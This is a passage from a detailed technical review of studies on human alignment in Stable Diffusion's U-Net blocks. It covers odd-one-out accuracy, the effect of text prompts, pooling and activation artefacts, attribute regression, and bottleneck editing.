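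The detailed probed scores all use a penalty strength of 0.1. This might be why Turbo's best probed score is 55.60% in the comparison with other models but 54.5% in the block-by-block results.

### Adding a text prompt

In the results so far, the network received only the noised photograph. This is the fairest version of the test, since the human participants also saw pictures without names. But people normally use Stable Diffusion with a prompt, so Linhardt and colleagues repeated the test with the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the object's name, taken from the image's file name.

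The text prompt makes little difference at low noise. At 20% noise, it raises the Up 1 score from 45.3% to 45.4% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 43.2% to 44.0% in 2.1, and from 45.4% to 45.5% in Turbo. At high noise it makes a large difference because it prevents most of the drop in scores. At 90% noise, Up 1 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 44.5% with the prompt and 36.7% without it. The score drops more in 2.1, where Up 1 falls to 41.7% even with the prompt.

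Some deep blocks do better with a prompt and heavy noise than they ever do with an image alone. In 2.1, Mid peaks at 38.6% without text but reaches 41.1% at 90% noise with the object's name as the prompt. Down 3 rises from an image-only maximum of 39.9% to 42.1%, while Up 0 rises only from 36.8% to 37.4%.

Users may not always supply an object's exact name, so Linhardt and colleagues also tried captions from BLIP, a model that describes images in words, and got similar results. The table shows the best block at 90% noise in each condition, along with the score of the text embedding alone. They calculated the text embedding score without the U-Net by comparing the text encoder's output for the object names, using the vector of the last token before the padding.

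| Model | Image only | With object name | With caption | Text embedding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 37.6% (Down 2, Down 3) | 45.8% (Down 3) | 45.6% (Down 3) | 44.30% |
| 2.1 | 37.5% (Down 1) | 43.5% (Down 2) | 42.8% (Down 2) | 48.47% |
| Turbo | 37.0% (Down 1, Down 2) | 47.1% (Down 2) | 45.4% (Down 2) | 48.47% |

At 90% noise with a prompt, all three models have their best block in the encoder. Turbo's 47.1% is the highest zero-shot score in the study's block-by-block results. Turbo also gains the most from text, with Down 2 rising by 10.1 points. Linhardt and colleagues find this unsurprising, since its developers optimised Turbo to produce an image from pure noise in one step, with only the prompt as guidance.

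Most of these gains seem to come from the label rather than from better perception of the photograph. At 90% noise, accuracy is only about four points above chance with the image alone, but 11 to 15 points above chance with the object's name and no image. The gain also disappears when the photograph is clear. In effect, the test at high noise compares the words "cat", "dog" and "candelabra" after they have gone through part of the U-Net. The captions have the same problem because BLIP wrote them from the clean photographs, so they supply information about the object that the noise would otherwise hide, usually by naming it.

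After probing, adding the object's name as a prompt raises the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 2.1's best block from 54.48% to 57.24%. The text encoder's own output reaches 57.38%. The near match could be a coincidence, but it would be expected if the learned transformation extracts the label from the U-Net's activations. Braunstein and colleagues, whose method uses prompts without photographs, likewise found that human ratings of objects were easier to predict from the text encoder's output than from the U-Net.

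The U-Net does not simply pass the text embedding along, though. In 2.1, the text embedding alone scores 48.47%, but no block exceeds 44.0% when given the same object names. In 1.5, Down 3 instead beats the text embedding by 1.5 points, which might come partly from the remaining traces of the image and partly from how cross-attention transforms the text.

A simple control would be to give the network a photograph of a dog with the prompt "a photo of a candelabra" and check which of the two its representation resembles. This would help separate the effect of the image from that of the label, but Linhardt and colleagues do not report such a test. They interpret their results as a hint that abstract textual information matters most early in generation, when the latent is noisiest. That is reasonable, but their inputs were noised photographs, and they did not record activations while the model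 was generating.

### Explanations for the weak bottleneck

Linhardt and colleagues expected the bottleneck to perform better because editing experiments on smaller diffusion models without text conditioning had found meaningful directions there. They speculate that the difference comes from the training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on a very diverse collection, so its representation might be too complex for simple linear methods to extract concepts from it. Nobody seems to have tested this by training the same U-Net on narrow and broad collections.

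Two of their own results count against this explanation. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on the same diverse collection, yet its bottleneck (Mid) scores almost the same as Up 1. And in 2.1, a linear transformation closes about half of the gap between Mid and Up 1, which should not happen if linear methods failed specifically at the bottleneck.

Linhardt and colleagues also ask whether the U-Net's structure affects the scores, which looks like a more promising explanation. Skip connections link Down 2 directly to Up 1. In 2.1, Up 1 scores best even though its other input comes from Up 0, the worst block in the network. Plausibly, much of Up 1's score comes from activations that bypassed the bottleneck through the skip connections. If so, the bottleneck in 2.1 may only need to represent what the skip connections don't already supply. Researchers could check this by scoring Up 1 with the skip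 connections switched off or by scoring its two inputs separately, but Linhardt and colleagues did not run either test.

The arrangement of blocks cannot fully explain the dip, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the same arrangement and no dip. Stable Diffusion 2.1 differs from 1.5 in its text encoder and its training target, the v-objective, and Turbo descends from the same line as 2.1. Either difference could be responsible, and the study's results don't show which. Loos and Linhardt later found that Up 0 carries an especially strong signal of position in the image, which might also affect its score.

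Another of their questions is whether learning to reconstruct images is simply unrelated to human alignment. This could account for the low scores overall, though not for the dip, since all the blocks share one training objective. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, cite the Stable Diffusion result as still standing, and they point out that comparisons of this kind mix up the objective with architecture, scale and data. To isolate the objective, they trained a series of networks with the same architecture and data on a weighted mixture:

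```
objective = alpha * (generative term) + (1 - alpha) * (discriminative term)
```

The generative term rewards the network for assigning high probability to real images, and the discriminative term rewards it for classifying them correctly. The team rescaled the generative term during training so that both terms would have comparable influence. They compared the networks with people on six measures, including judgments of gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, and reliance on shape or texture. The most human-like networks were always trained on a mix of the two terms, often with alpha near 0.5.

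This makes it more plausible that a purely generative objective limits human alignment. It does not test the idea for Stable Diffusion, because the networks were not denoisers and the six comparisons did not include the odd-one-out task. It is also unclear where Stable Diffusion would fall on the scale, since captions give it some of the information that category labels give a classifier.

Finally, Linhardt and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity might be the wrong measure, or that only a non-linear transformation could reveal the relevant structure. Both possibilities remain open, but the large gains from linear probing at Mid and Up 0 in 2.1 show that the choice of measure strongly affects results for the blocks with the worst zero-shot scores.

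### Other models, other photographs and smaller parts

There appears to be no replication of the experiment as of December 2026, and no odd-one-out scores for newer diffusion models such as FLUX. The follow-up by Loos and Linhardt uses the same three models to study a different question. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison on THINGS, analysed 162 models, but the training objectives it lists are classification, self-supervised learning and matching images with text, not diffusion.

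*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) covers 25 models, including many newer generative ones, at different noise levels, but it correlates differences in their loss with people's ratings of how natural images look. Agreement with people tended to peak earlier in denoising, at a higher noise level, than the models' sensitivity to the changes in the images. This fits loosely with the finding that human alignment in Stable Diffusion is not highest when noise is lowest. The loss describes the network's final output, so the study can't show which block is most aligned.

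Another limitation is that the experiment used only one photograph per object. The one-point gap between Mid and Up 1 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is far larger than the random error, but it might not hold with different photographs. Mahner, Lam and colleagues used 12 photographs per object, and repeating the diffusion experiment on such a set would give some idea of how much the results for each block depend on the photographs.

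The scores also describe whole blocks, so a single layer inside Up 1, or inside a low-scoring block, could be more human-aligned than anything in the tables.

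## How pooling and artefacts in the activations affect the scores

Every U-Net score in the tables above comes from averaging a grid of activations into one vector. Other pooling methods could give different scores. The average also includes some activations that have little to do with what the photograph shows.

### Averaging compared with the alternatives

Linhardt and colleagues compared four methods on selected layers of Stable Diffusion 2.1, using one million triplets:

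- no pooling, which joins all grid positions into one long vector
- max pooling, which keeps each channel's largest value anywhere in the grid
- average pooling
- principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most

Average pooling scored higher than max pooling and at least as high as no pooling. PCA generally scored slightly higher than no pooling, but neither PCA nor average pooling was consistently better than the other.

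It may seem odd that throwing away the location of everything does no harm. The dot products suggest why. If a_p is the activation vector at position p of image a, and the grid has N positions, then

```
no pooling:  sum over p of a_p · b_p
averaging:   (1 / N^2) * sum over p and q of a_p · b_q
```

Without pooling, the calculation compares each position only with the same position in the other photograph, so a dog on the left hardly matches a dog on the right. Averaging compares every position in one photograph with every position in the other. For a 512 × 512 image, it also shortens the vector from Up 1 from 1.3 million numbers to 1,280.

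Loos (2025), in *An analysis of representation similarities in latent diffusion models*, points out that averaging mixes the object with its background. A small object in a large scene contributes little to the average, whereas the THINGS participants were told to focus on the object. Nobody seems to have scored the blocks using only the positions that the object covers.

Averaging looks reasonable in this comparison. But the comparison covers one model and only some of its layers, so another pooling method could change the ranking of all nine blocks.

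### Centring

PCA first centres the data by subtracting the average vector of all images from each image's vector. Linhardt and colleagues found that almost all of PCA's small gain came from this step.

To see why centring can matter, write each image's vector as r_a = m + d_a, where m is the same for all images and d_a is specific to image a. A large m pushes every cosine similarity towards 1. This would not affect odd-one-out accuracy if the order of the similarities stayed the same, but the order can change. If m is at right angles to the image-specific parts and much longer than they are, then

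```
cos(r_a, r_b) ≈ 1 - |d_a - d_b|^2 / (2 |m|^2)
```

The cosine now ranks pairs by the distance between d_a and d_b instead of the angle between them. Take three images and three channels, where the first channel is always 10, the second responds to animals and the third to tools:

- dog: (10, 4, 0)
- cat: (10, 1, 0)
- hammer: (10, 0, 1)

| Pair | Cosine with the shared 10 | Cosine without it |
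|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.961 | 1 |
| Cat and hammer | 0.990 | 0 |
| Dog and hammer | 0.924 | 0 |

When the shared channel is included, the dog is the odd one out because the cat and the hammer both produce weak responses. Removing the channel makes the hammer the odd one out.

The gain from centring was small in Stable Diffusion 2.1, so a shared component probably doesn't distort its scores much. However, Linhardt and colleagues describe this gain relative to unpooled vectors, and it could differ for averaged ones. Affine probing can also centre the data, since its offset b can cancel the contribution of m. Some of the improvement from probing may therefore come from centring.

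### Position signals and corner tokens

Loos and Linhardt looked for activations that do not reflect the local image content. At 5% noise, they ran 500 ImageNet photographs (100 each of German shepherds, boxers, tiger cats, pickup trucks and volcanoes) through the three models from the odd-one-out test. They call the channel values at one grid position a token.

Tokens from similar positions were similar even when they came from different photographs. To measure this, Loos and Linhardt trained a linear probe on 80% of the images to predict a token's row and column. On the remaining images, the probe was right more than 90% of the time for blocks from Down 2 to Up 1. The task is easier on a coarse grid, where a random guess among eight rows is right 12.5% of the time, but the outer blocks still did worse when the probe only had to predict a coarser position. The results were broadly consistent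 across the three models.

Stable Diffusion does not give its U-Net explicit information about position. Loos found that when the image size changes, the position signal in the activations follows the distance to the nearest border. He suggests that this signal comes from the convolutions, which pad the edges of the grid with zeros.

Averaging should make this position signal mostly harmless. If each token is the sum of a content part and a position part, the average of the position parts is the same for every photograph, so it becomes part of m and centring removes it. Real tokens may not separate so cleanly into these two parts. Loos tried to cancel the position signal by subtracting the representation of an empty image, and this made matching points between photographs worse. But an empty image also has content, such as its colour, so the subtraction may have removed more than position.

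The position signal is most visible after Up 0, the lowest-scoring block in Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 20% noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Loos estimates that position adds 5.48% to the total matching errors at Up 0 but 0.027% at Up 1. Yet Up 0 scores about six points higher in 1.5 than in 2.1, so the position signal alone can't explain the low score in 2.1.

Tokens in the corners of the grid also tend to resemble each other. This could simply be because corners usually show background, so Loos and Linhardt processed each photograph in two ways and compared the results. In one, they cropped the photograph before running the network, which put certain parts of it in the corners. In the other, they ran the network on the whole photograph and then discarded the outermost tokens. The remaining tokens cover the same parts of the photograph, but those parts were not in the corners during processing.

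For tokens in Stable Diffusion 1.5, being in a corner increased similarity in Down 2, Down 3, Mid and Up 0, but not in Up 1. In 2.1 and Turbo, it sharply reduced similarity at Up 0. The results for tokens along the borders were inconclusive.

Like the position signal, a pattern common to all corners adds to m, and it contributes more when the grid is smaller. For a 512 × 512 image, the four corners are 6% of the positions recorded after Mid, 1.6% of those after Up 0 and 0.4% of those after Up 1. The corners can therefore affect Mid more than Up 1, but in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Mid scores within a point of Up 1 despite its unusual corners.

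### High-norm patches in Up 1

Loos and Linhardt also found small patches of tokens whose vectors have an unusually high norm (length). In Up 1 and Up 2, these patches are typically 2 × 2 tokens. The researchers labelled them by hand and found at least one in about 25% of the photographs for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The patches also occur in 2.1 and Turbo, but Loos did not find similar ones in SDXL, a later and larger U-Net model.

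The anomalous tokens have an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 with each other, compared with 0.055 for Up 1 tokens in general. Their locations vary with the photograph, the model and the noise level. They tend to disappear at very low noise, and the number of high-norm outliers grows as noise increases.

These patches, unlike the position signal, affect only some images, so centring can't fully remove them. Two unrelated photographs that both contain a patch will look more similar than they should. If a quarter of the THINGS photographs had a patch, 14% of triplets would have one in exactly two of their three images.

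A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Up 1 has 1,024 positions for a 512 × 512 image. If the ordinary tokens have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.055 with each other, their average has a length of only about 0.24, because they point in such different directions. A patch with four tokens of length 4 (a figure chosen for illustration) would add a vector of length 0.014 to this average, about 6% of its length, because these tokens mostly point the same way. If two images both have such a patch, their cosine rises by at most 0.004. Ten patches in each image could raise it by as much as 0.26.

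A single patch is therefore unlikely to matter except in close triplets, but many patches, or tokens with much larger norms, could matter a lot. Max pooling is more vulnerable because four extreme tokens can set a channel's value regardless of the other 1,020. This might partly explain why it scored worse than averaging.

A different kind of high-norm patch, made up of roughly one to nine neighbouring tokens, occurs in Down 0 and Up 3. These patches stay in place over a wide range of noise levels and sometimes appear at the same spot in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. They may contribute to the low alignment scores of Down 0 and Up 3.

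### Whether the artefacts could change the ranking

The most aligned block, Up 1, has both a strong position signal and high-norm patches. Nobody appears to have repeated the odd-one-out test after removing either, and Loos and Linhardt leave the practical impact of the artefacts to future work.

The existing probing results provide a partial check. Applying a linear transformation before or after averaging gives the same result, so the weight matrix W can suppress the direction that the anomalous tokens share, and the offset can cancel m. At low to moderate noise, Up 1 still scores highest after probing, so its lead is unlikely to depend on the artefacts, although probing also changes the representation in many other ways.

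If the patches are only noise, they should lower Up 1's score, and removing them would increase its lead. But Loos and Linhardt suggest that the network could be using them to store information about the whole image, as some vision transformers seem to do with high-norm tokens. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes the earlier claim that these tokens hold little local information but encode global context. If the same is true of the patches in Up 1, removing them could make the layer's averaged vector less human-aligned.

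Loos's results on depth estimation don't settle whether the high-norm patches affect the scores. A linear probe predicted depth better than average at these patches, probably because they tend to lie in areas where depth is easy to estimate. The probe may also have learned to ignore the directions responsible for the high norms, which plain cosine similarity cannot do.

Researchers could directly test how pooling and artefacts affect the scores, without any new training, by scoring each block with centred vectors, with the high-norm positions left out, and with every token scaled to length 1 before averaging. Another option, which takes more compute, is *CleanDIFT* (2024), a light fine-tuning method that lets a diffusion model produce useful features from images without added noise. Loos thinks it might remove the Up 1 patches, since they are absent at step 0, but he did not test this.

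### Very large activations in diffusion transformers

Researchers disagree about whether diffusion transformers have high-norm tokens too. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, found them in intermediate layers, where they became less severe as noise increased, the opposite of the trend in Up 1. Adding registers, extra tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image, largely eliminated the outliers. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, found no noticeable outliers among image tokens in the models they trained, and only occasional ones in large text-to-image models. Registers still made the features smoother at high noise in their pixel-space models.

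Studies agree more that a few channels have very large values. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports values more than 100 times larger than the others in several diffusion transformers, but not in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They occur in the same one or two channels at every image position. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, channel 676 averages −44.5, while the median magnitude is 0.21. In FLUX, channels 154 and 1446 average 40.7 and −31.6, with a median of 0.13.

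Averaging over positions does not remove values that are large everywhere. In a FLUX model with 3,072 channels, the two channels with such values would account for about 98% of the averaged vector's squared length if all the others had the median magnitude. Two unrelated photographs would then have a cosine similarity near 0.98. The true figure depends on how large the other channels are, but an odd-one-out test on uncentred FLUX vectors could easily give a misleading result.

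With raw FLUX features, Gan and colleagues correctly matched 29.9% of points between photographs on one benchmark. Applying the model's own normalisation layer, which rescales channels according to the noise step and the prompt, raised this to 65.3%, and then setting the few remaining large channels to zero raised it to 67.1%. Loos likewise noticed that similarity maps for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX seemed more meaningful with centred cosine similarity.

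It is less clear that these channels are mere artefacts. In *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disrupted them in a single layer during generation. The images lost fine detail but mostly kept their objects and layout. The activations hardly changed in size across 1,000 prompts but grew as the noise level fell, so a shared component could affect scores differently at different noise levels.

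Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, argue that the large channels carry meaning. In one FLUX model, clustering image positions by their 12 largest channels produced masks whose overlap with the main subject was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.2 for the 12 smallest channels. Copying large activations from one generation into another also moved the second image towards the first image's prompt.

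The two studies may disagree partly because they intervened differently. Turri and colleagues selected more channels than the one or two that Gan, Tu and colleagues identified, and in their disruption test they zeroed channels in all layers at every step. Centring the channels seems safer than deleting them for a test of human alignment, because it subtracts their average value but keeps any differences between images.

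## Predicting human-rated concepts and attributes from the activations

Affine probing showed that a block can contain what people care about even when its cosine similarities disagree with them. Regression goes further by testing one concept at a time. Researchers take a human score for each object, such as how red it is, and fit a linear formula that predicts the score from the block's representation r:

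```
predicted score = w · r + c
```

The vector w has one weight per channel, and c is a constant. Two studies have fitted this formula for Stable Diffusion, both with ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. If the formula also works for objects left out of the fitting, a linear probe can extract the concept from the block, but this doesn't show that the network uses the concept when it removes noise.

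### VICE dimensions by block

Linhardt and colleagues predicted the 45 VICE dimensions from each block of Stable Diffusion 2.1, using noised THINGS photographs and no text prompt. They fitted the formula on four fifths of the data, tested it on the remaining fifth, and measured its success with

```
R^2 = 1 - (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)
```

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than giving every object the average score.

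At 20% noise, most dimensions are easiest to predict from Up 1, except for red, green and yellow, which can be predicted from shallower blocks. This makes sense because the latent already contains a photograph's colours and averaging over positions preserves the overall tint, while recognising an animal takes more processing.

Linhardt and colleagues also asked whether abstract concepts are represented deeper in the network than concrete ones. Apart from colours, they found little difference in where in the network each concept can be read out. So the bottleneck of 2.1, which has low odd-one-out accuracy, doesn't seem to specialise in a group of concepts that the overall score misses.

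Each regression fits 1,280 weights, one per channel, to about 1,480 objects, so the results depend heavily on the penalty. As with affine probing, the comparison is fairest among the blocks from Down 2 to Up 1, which have the same number of channels. Down 0 and Up 3 may do worse partly because they have fewer.

VICE derives its dimensions from the same kind of human choices about the same photographs as the odd-one-out test, so Up 1's lead here does not independently confirm the odd-one-out result. When Muttenthaler and colleagues ran both tests on dozens of other vision models, accuracy after regression correlated at 0.98 with accuracy after affine probing. Regression adds detail about single concepts. In most of those models, the dimensions that matter most for human choices had an R² above 0.7, and the fit got worse as the dimensions became less important.

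### Which concepts survive noise

Most dimensions remain about equally predictable up to 40% noise and then decline. Some improve slightly up to about 30%. The "circular" and "string-related" dimensions keep improving up to 40%, and green and yellow improve slightly up to 80%.

Above 50% noise, colours also become easier to predict from the inner blocks (Down 3, Mid and Up 0). Linhardt and colleagues take this to mean that colour matters in these blocks only early in generation. When the latent is nearly clean, each position already shows its own colour, and the skip connections can carry it past the bottleneck. When the latent is very noisy, the network has to combine evidence from distant positions to estimate colour, which could explain why the inner blocks then represent it. But the regressions only show that colour can be predicted from these blocks. Switching off the colour directions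 there would better test whether the network needs them.

### Predicting ratings of nouns during generation

Braunstein and colleagues used a dataset in which people rated words instead of photographs. It covers 1,000 concrete nouns and 229 attributes, mostly phrased as questions such as "Is it dangerous?" and "Does it have corners?". At least three people rated each noun on each attribute from 1 to 5, and the dataset records the median.

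The team generated 50 images for each noun, using the noun as the prompt and varying the starting noise. They recorded the U-Net's bottleneck activations and output in each of the 50 iterations, as well as the activations after each of the 12 blocks of the CLIP text encoder. The output is the latent feature map that one iteration passes to the next, and the last of these maps becomes the picture.

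The team reduced the dimensionality of the activations with PCA, then fitted a separate ridge regression for each attribute at each of these 112 points. They split the nouns into five groups of 200 and tested each regression on a group held out from training. A probe trained to predict danger from nouns such as "bear" could therefore succeed only if it generalized to new nouns.

The measure of success was the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in the same units as the ratings:

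```
RMSE = sqrt(average of (rating - prediction)^2)
```

They also shuffled the ratings 2,500 times to see how often a probe would do as well by chance. At the final output, 99.74% of the probes did better than chance at the 5% significance level. At the text encoder's output, the only attributes that failed this test in at least one group were being a person, having a specific gender, having feathers and being dense. Nearly all nouns have the same rating on the first three, so a regression has little variation to learn from. Density depends on the ratio of weight to size, and captions rarely mention it.

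### Where the error is lowest

The prediction error is lowest at the final layer of the text encoder, and significantly higher at every point in the U-Net. Within the U-Net, it is lower at the bottleneck than at the output in all 50 iterations. At the bottleneck it hardly changes during generation, while at the output it rises over the early iterations and then levels off.

Braunstein and colleagues explain the rise as a shift from the meaning of the object to visual detail. This is consistent with *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (Premkumar, 2025), which studied models that denoise pixels directly and found that much of the information in the network goes into reconstructing fine detail. Guidance, a technique that strengthens the effect of the prompt, influenced the content of the image early and tapered off as the details appeared.

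The comparison with the text encoder is less fair than it looks, because the 50 images of a noun all share one set of ratings. If the model generates a red car and a green car, the probe has to predict the same greenness for both. For a given noun, the average squared error splits into two parts:

```
average squared error = (rating - average prediction)^2 + variance of the 50 predictions
```

For the text encoder, the second part is zero because the same word always has the same encoding. In the U-Net, every difference between the 50 images that affects the prediction adds to the error, even if the probe is right on average. This may also partly explain why the output error rises. Early on, the network can only estimate what pictures of a car have in common, and later its output becomes a particular car. Averaging the 50 representations of each noun before fitting would remove most of this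 disadvantage, but Braunstein and colleagues treated each one as a separate example.

The output has only four channels, so the 1,550 or more principal components used there must come from a grid that preserves spatial position. This is another disadvantage, because a linear probe on such a grid needs separate weights for a wheel on the left and a wheel on the right.

### Spatial and non-spatial attributes

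Braunstein and colleagues classed attributes as spatial if they concerned size, shape, colour, material, parts or other physical properties, and as non-spatial otherwise. Non-spatial attributes, such as "Do you love it?", had a lower average error than spatial ones at the text encoder, the bottleneck and the output, although one would expect an image generator to represent physical properties best.

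Prediction error also differed among smaller groups of attributes. Everywhere, it was below average for attributes related to being alive, such as "Can it bite or sting?", and above average for low-level visual properties, such as verticality and the curviness of lines. Size was easier than average to predict at the bottleneck and harder than average at the output. Braunstein and colleagues suggest this is because size is a property of the whole object, which the compact bottleneck can express more easily than any single position in the output.

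Comparing groups of attributes by RMSE is risky because attributes differ in how much their ratings vary. Suppose one attribute's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the probe's error is 0.45, while for another attribute the standard deviation is 1.5 and the error is 0.9. The first error is half as large, but that probe explains only 19% of the variance, compared with 64% for the second. Many attributes for living things, such as being an insect, have the lowest rating for almost all nouns, so even a constant guess gives a small error. R² would show how much of the difference between groups remains after accounting for this variation.

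The spatial group also includes "Would you find it in a school?" and "Is it electronic?", which have more to do with knowledge than with appearance. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that Stable Diffusion represents physical properties poorly. Comparisons between locations for the same attribute, such as those for size, don't have these problems.

### Which attributes go together

People's ratings of different attributes are often related. Scary things tend to be dangerous, for example. Braunstein and colleagues call two attributes entangled if they are significantly similar or significantly opposite, and disentangled otherwise. For people, they calculated the cosine similarity between the ratings of the two attributes across nouns. For the model, they calculated it between the weight vectors of the two probes. They then compared the results for every pair of attributes:

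| Location | Entangled only in the probes | Entangled only in the ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 3.7% | 31.5% | 64.8% |
| Bottleneck | 10.1% | 19.0% | 70.9% |
| Output | 20.2% | 4.0% | 75.8% |

The text encoder often separates attributes that go together in people's ratings, while the output more often links attributes that people keep apart. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the text encoder represents attributes most clearly and that this clarity declines during generation.

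In the last column, agreement with people is lowest at the text encoder and highest at the output, which fits badly with the paper's broader claim that the text encoder is the most human-like part of the model. Separating attributes more cleanly than people do may be useful, but it departs from human judgment.

The trend may also partly come from the method. Whether a cosine similarity counts as significant depends on the number of values in the two vectors. If the values are shuffled at random, the threshold is roughly

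```
|cosine| > 1.645 / sqrt(n)
```

where n is the number of principal components. The text encoder probes use about 120 components, which gives a threshold of 0.15. For the bottleneck, the team searched between 600 and 1,100 components, with thresholds of 0.05 to 0.07. For the output, they searched between 1,550 and 1,950, with a threshold of about 0.04. A pair of probes with a cosine of 0.1 would therefore count as disentangled at the text encoder and entangled at the output. This pushes the results in the same direction as the reported trend, so the table can't establish that attributes become more entangled during generation.

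### The missing decoder blocks

The lower error at the bottleneck is compatible with the finding that Up 1 is the most human-aligned block, because Braunstein and colleagues did not probe any of the four Up blocks. Readability could rise from Mid to Up 1 and then fall towards the output, in which case measurements at only the two ends would show a decline.

Other experiments on Stable Diffusion, including the odd-one-out test after affine probing, show the same rise and fall. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) trained small classifiers to recognise pet breeds from activations recorded with an empty prompt. At 2.5% noise, accuracy rose from 69.97% at the bottleneck to 88.61% at Up 1 in version 1.5, and from 56.80% to 84.74% in version 2.1. It dropped sharply from Up 2 onwards, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the later blocks being closer to the task of reconstructing pixels.

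These experiments used existing photographs without a description, so Up 1 might not be the best block when the network generates images from nouns. With the object's name as a prompt and 90% noise, Down 3 had the highest odd-one-out accuracy in version 1.5. Kim and colleagues also found a much smaller gap between the bottleneck and Up 1 for broad categories, and many of the 229 attributes are broad. The results are compatible, but finding out whether Up 1 also beats the bottleneck during generation would require probing it there.

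### Does the meaning come from the text encoder?

Braunstein and colleagues found that when the prompt is a single noun, people's ratings of that noun are easier to predict from the text encoder than from the bottleneck or the output. They conclude more broadly that the text encoder determines Stable Diffusion's human-like representation of objects and that denoising acts as a "visual decoder" for it, but their results support only the narrower claim.

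The stronger version is almost built into the experiment, since the U-Net gets no photograph and all its information about the noun comes from the prompt. In the notation of information theory, where I(a; b) is the amount of information that b carries about a,

```
I(ratings; U-Net activations) <= I(ratings; text encoding)
```

The U-Net could make that information easier to extract with a linear probe, as later layers of a network often do, but it could not add any. It also has little need to preserve all of it, because it can draw a good bear without representing whether people love bears, and because the prompt enters the network again in every iteration, both before and within the bottleneck. Braunstein and colleagues suggest that this repeated input could explain the nearly constant error in the bottleneck.

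The VICE regressions avoid this problem because they use photographs without descriptions, and Linhardt and colleagues could still predict many human concepts from the U-Net's activations. In version 1.5, the U-Net's best odd-one-out accuracy from photographs alone is slightly higher than the text encoder's accuracy from the objects' names, though in 2.1 the text encoder is more accurate. So the U-Net does more than pass on information from the prompt, at least when it is given a picture.

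The model also fills in details that the prompt leaves open. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a separate classifier to label the apparent gender in each image. Linear probes predicted the label from the U-Net's activations during generation. They were most accurate near the middle block, and more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, which bring in information from the prompt.

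Zaleska and colleagues then shifted the activations along the directions the probes had found, to make the images more balanced. Their measure of imbalance, which is 0 when the generated images match the target proportions, was 0.564 for gender in the original model. It fell to 0.085 when they intervened after self-attention, but only to 0.365 after cross-attention. This is stronger evidence than probing alone, since the intervention changed the images. The results are still compatible with calling the U-Net a visual decoder, if a decoder can add details that the text doesn't specify.

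In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. They tested it after 6, 13 and 21 of 28 denoising steps. Accuracy on content stated in the prompt stayed about the same, but accuracy on details the network filled in tended to improve with later steps. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, while accuracy on textures, clothing and colours improved more.

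The late improvement for colour seems to conflict with the VICE regressions, where colour information in the inner blocks increased with noise, but the two tests measure different things. A noised photograph retains traces of its overall colours, whereas an image still being generated may not yet have a definite colour for a particular coat. Some answers about unstated details may also be guesses from the prompt. For example, a language model that identifies a polar bear from the activations can infer that it will be white.

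Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, also traced the prompt's influence. They added noise to the encoding of a key word so that Stable Diffusion no longer followed the prompt, then restored the activations of one layer at a time from an undamaged run. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, brought the right content back. In the U-Net, many layers had some effect, and which layers mattered differed between objects, style, colour and action. Because information from the prompt is spread across the U-Net, a probe at one location may miss part of it.

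The concentrated part may be specific to models with a single CLIP text encoder. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports no such layer in SDXL, which combines two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5. Braunstein and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion with CLIP, so their result might not hold for these models either.

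None of these experiments can distinguish what the U-Net learned from images and what it learned from captions. An empty prompt removes the text during the test, but Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of captioned images. Networks can learn a good deal of this kind of meaning without text. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) predicted attributes of objects from various frozen networks, though not diffusion models, and found that encoders trained only on images did about as well as language models, even for attributes about function or general knowledge.

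Braunstein and colleagues want to probe diffusion models trained without text, but say the necessary dataset of images and attribute labels does not exist. Oneata and colleagues have assembled similar data, with 278 attributes for all 1,854 THINGS objects, which already have photographs. The labels describe kinds of object rather than individual pictures, and GPT-4o filled in those people had not supplied, but they would be good enough for a first comparison of the same U-Net trained with and without captions.

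## Editing experiments at the bottleneck and in other blocks

To test whether the network uses a concept that a regression can predict from a block's activations, researchers change those activations during generation and see what happens to the image. Many early experiments of this kind focused on the bottleneck, and they are the main reason people came to think of it as the most meaningful layer.

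### Why researchers expected meaning at the bottleneck

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, make a picture from a single vector, and moving that vector in a fixed direction can add a smile to any face. Diffusion models start from a noisy image, and changing that image directly tends to distort the result. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) looked inside the U-Net for a substitute for the GAN vector and chose the bottleneck activations, which they called h-space.

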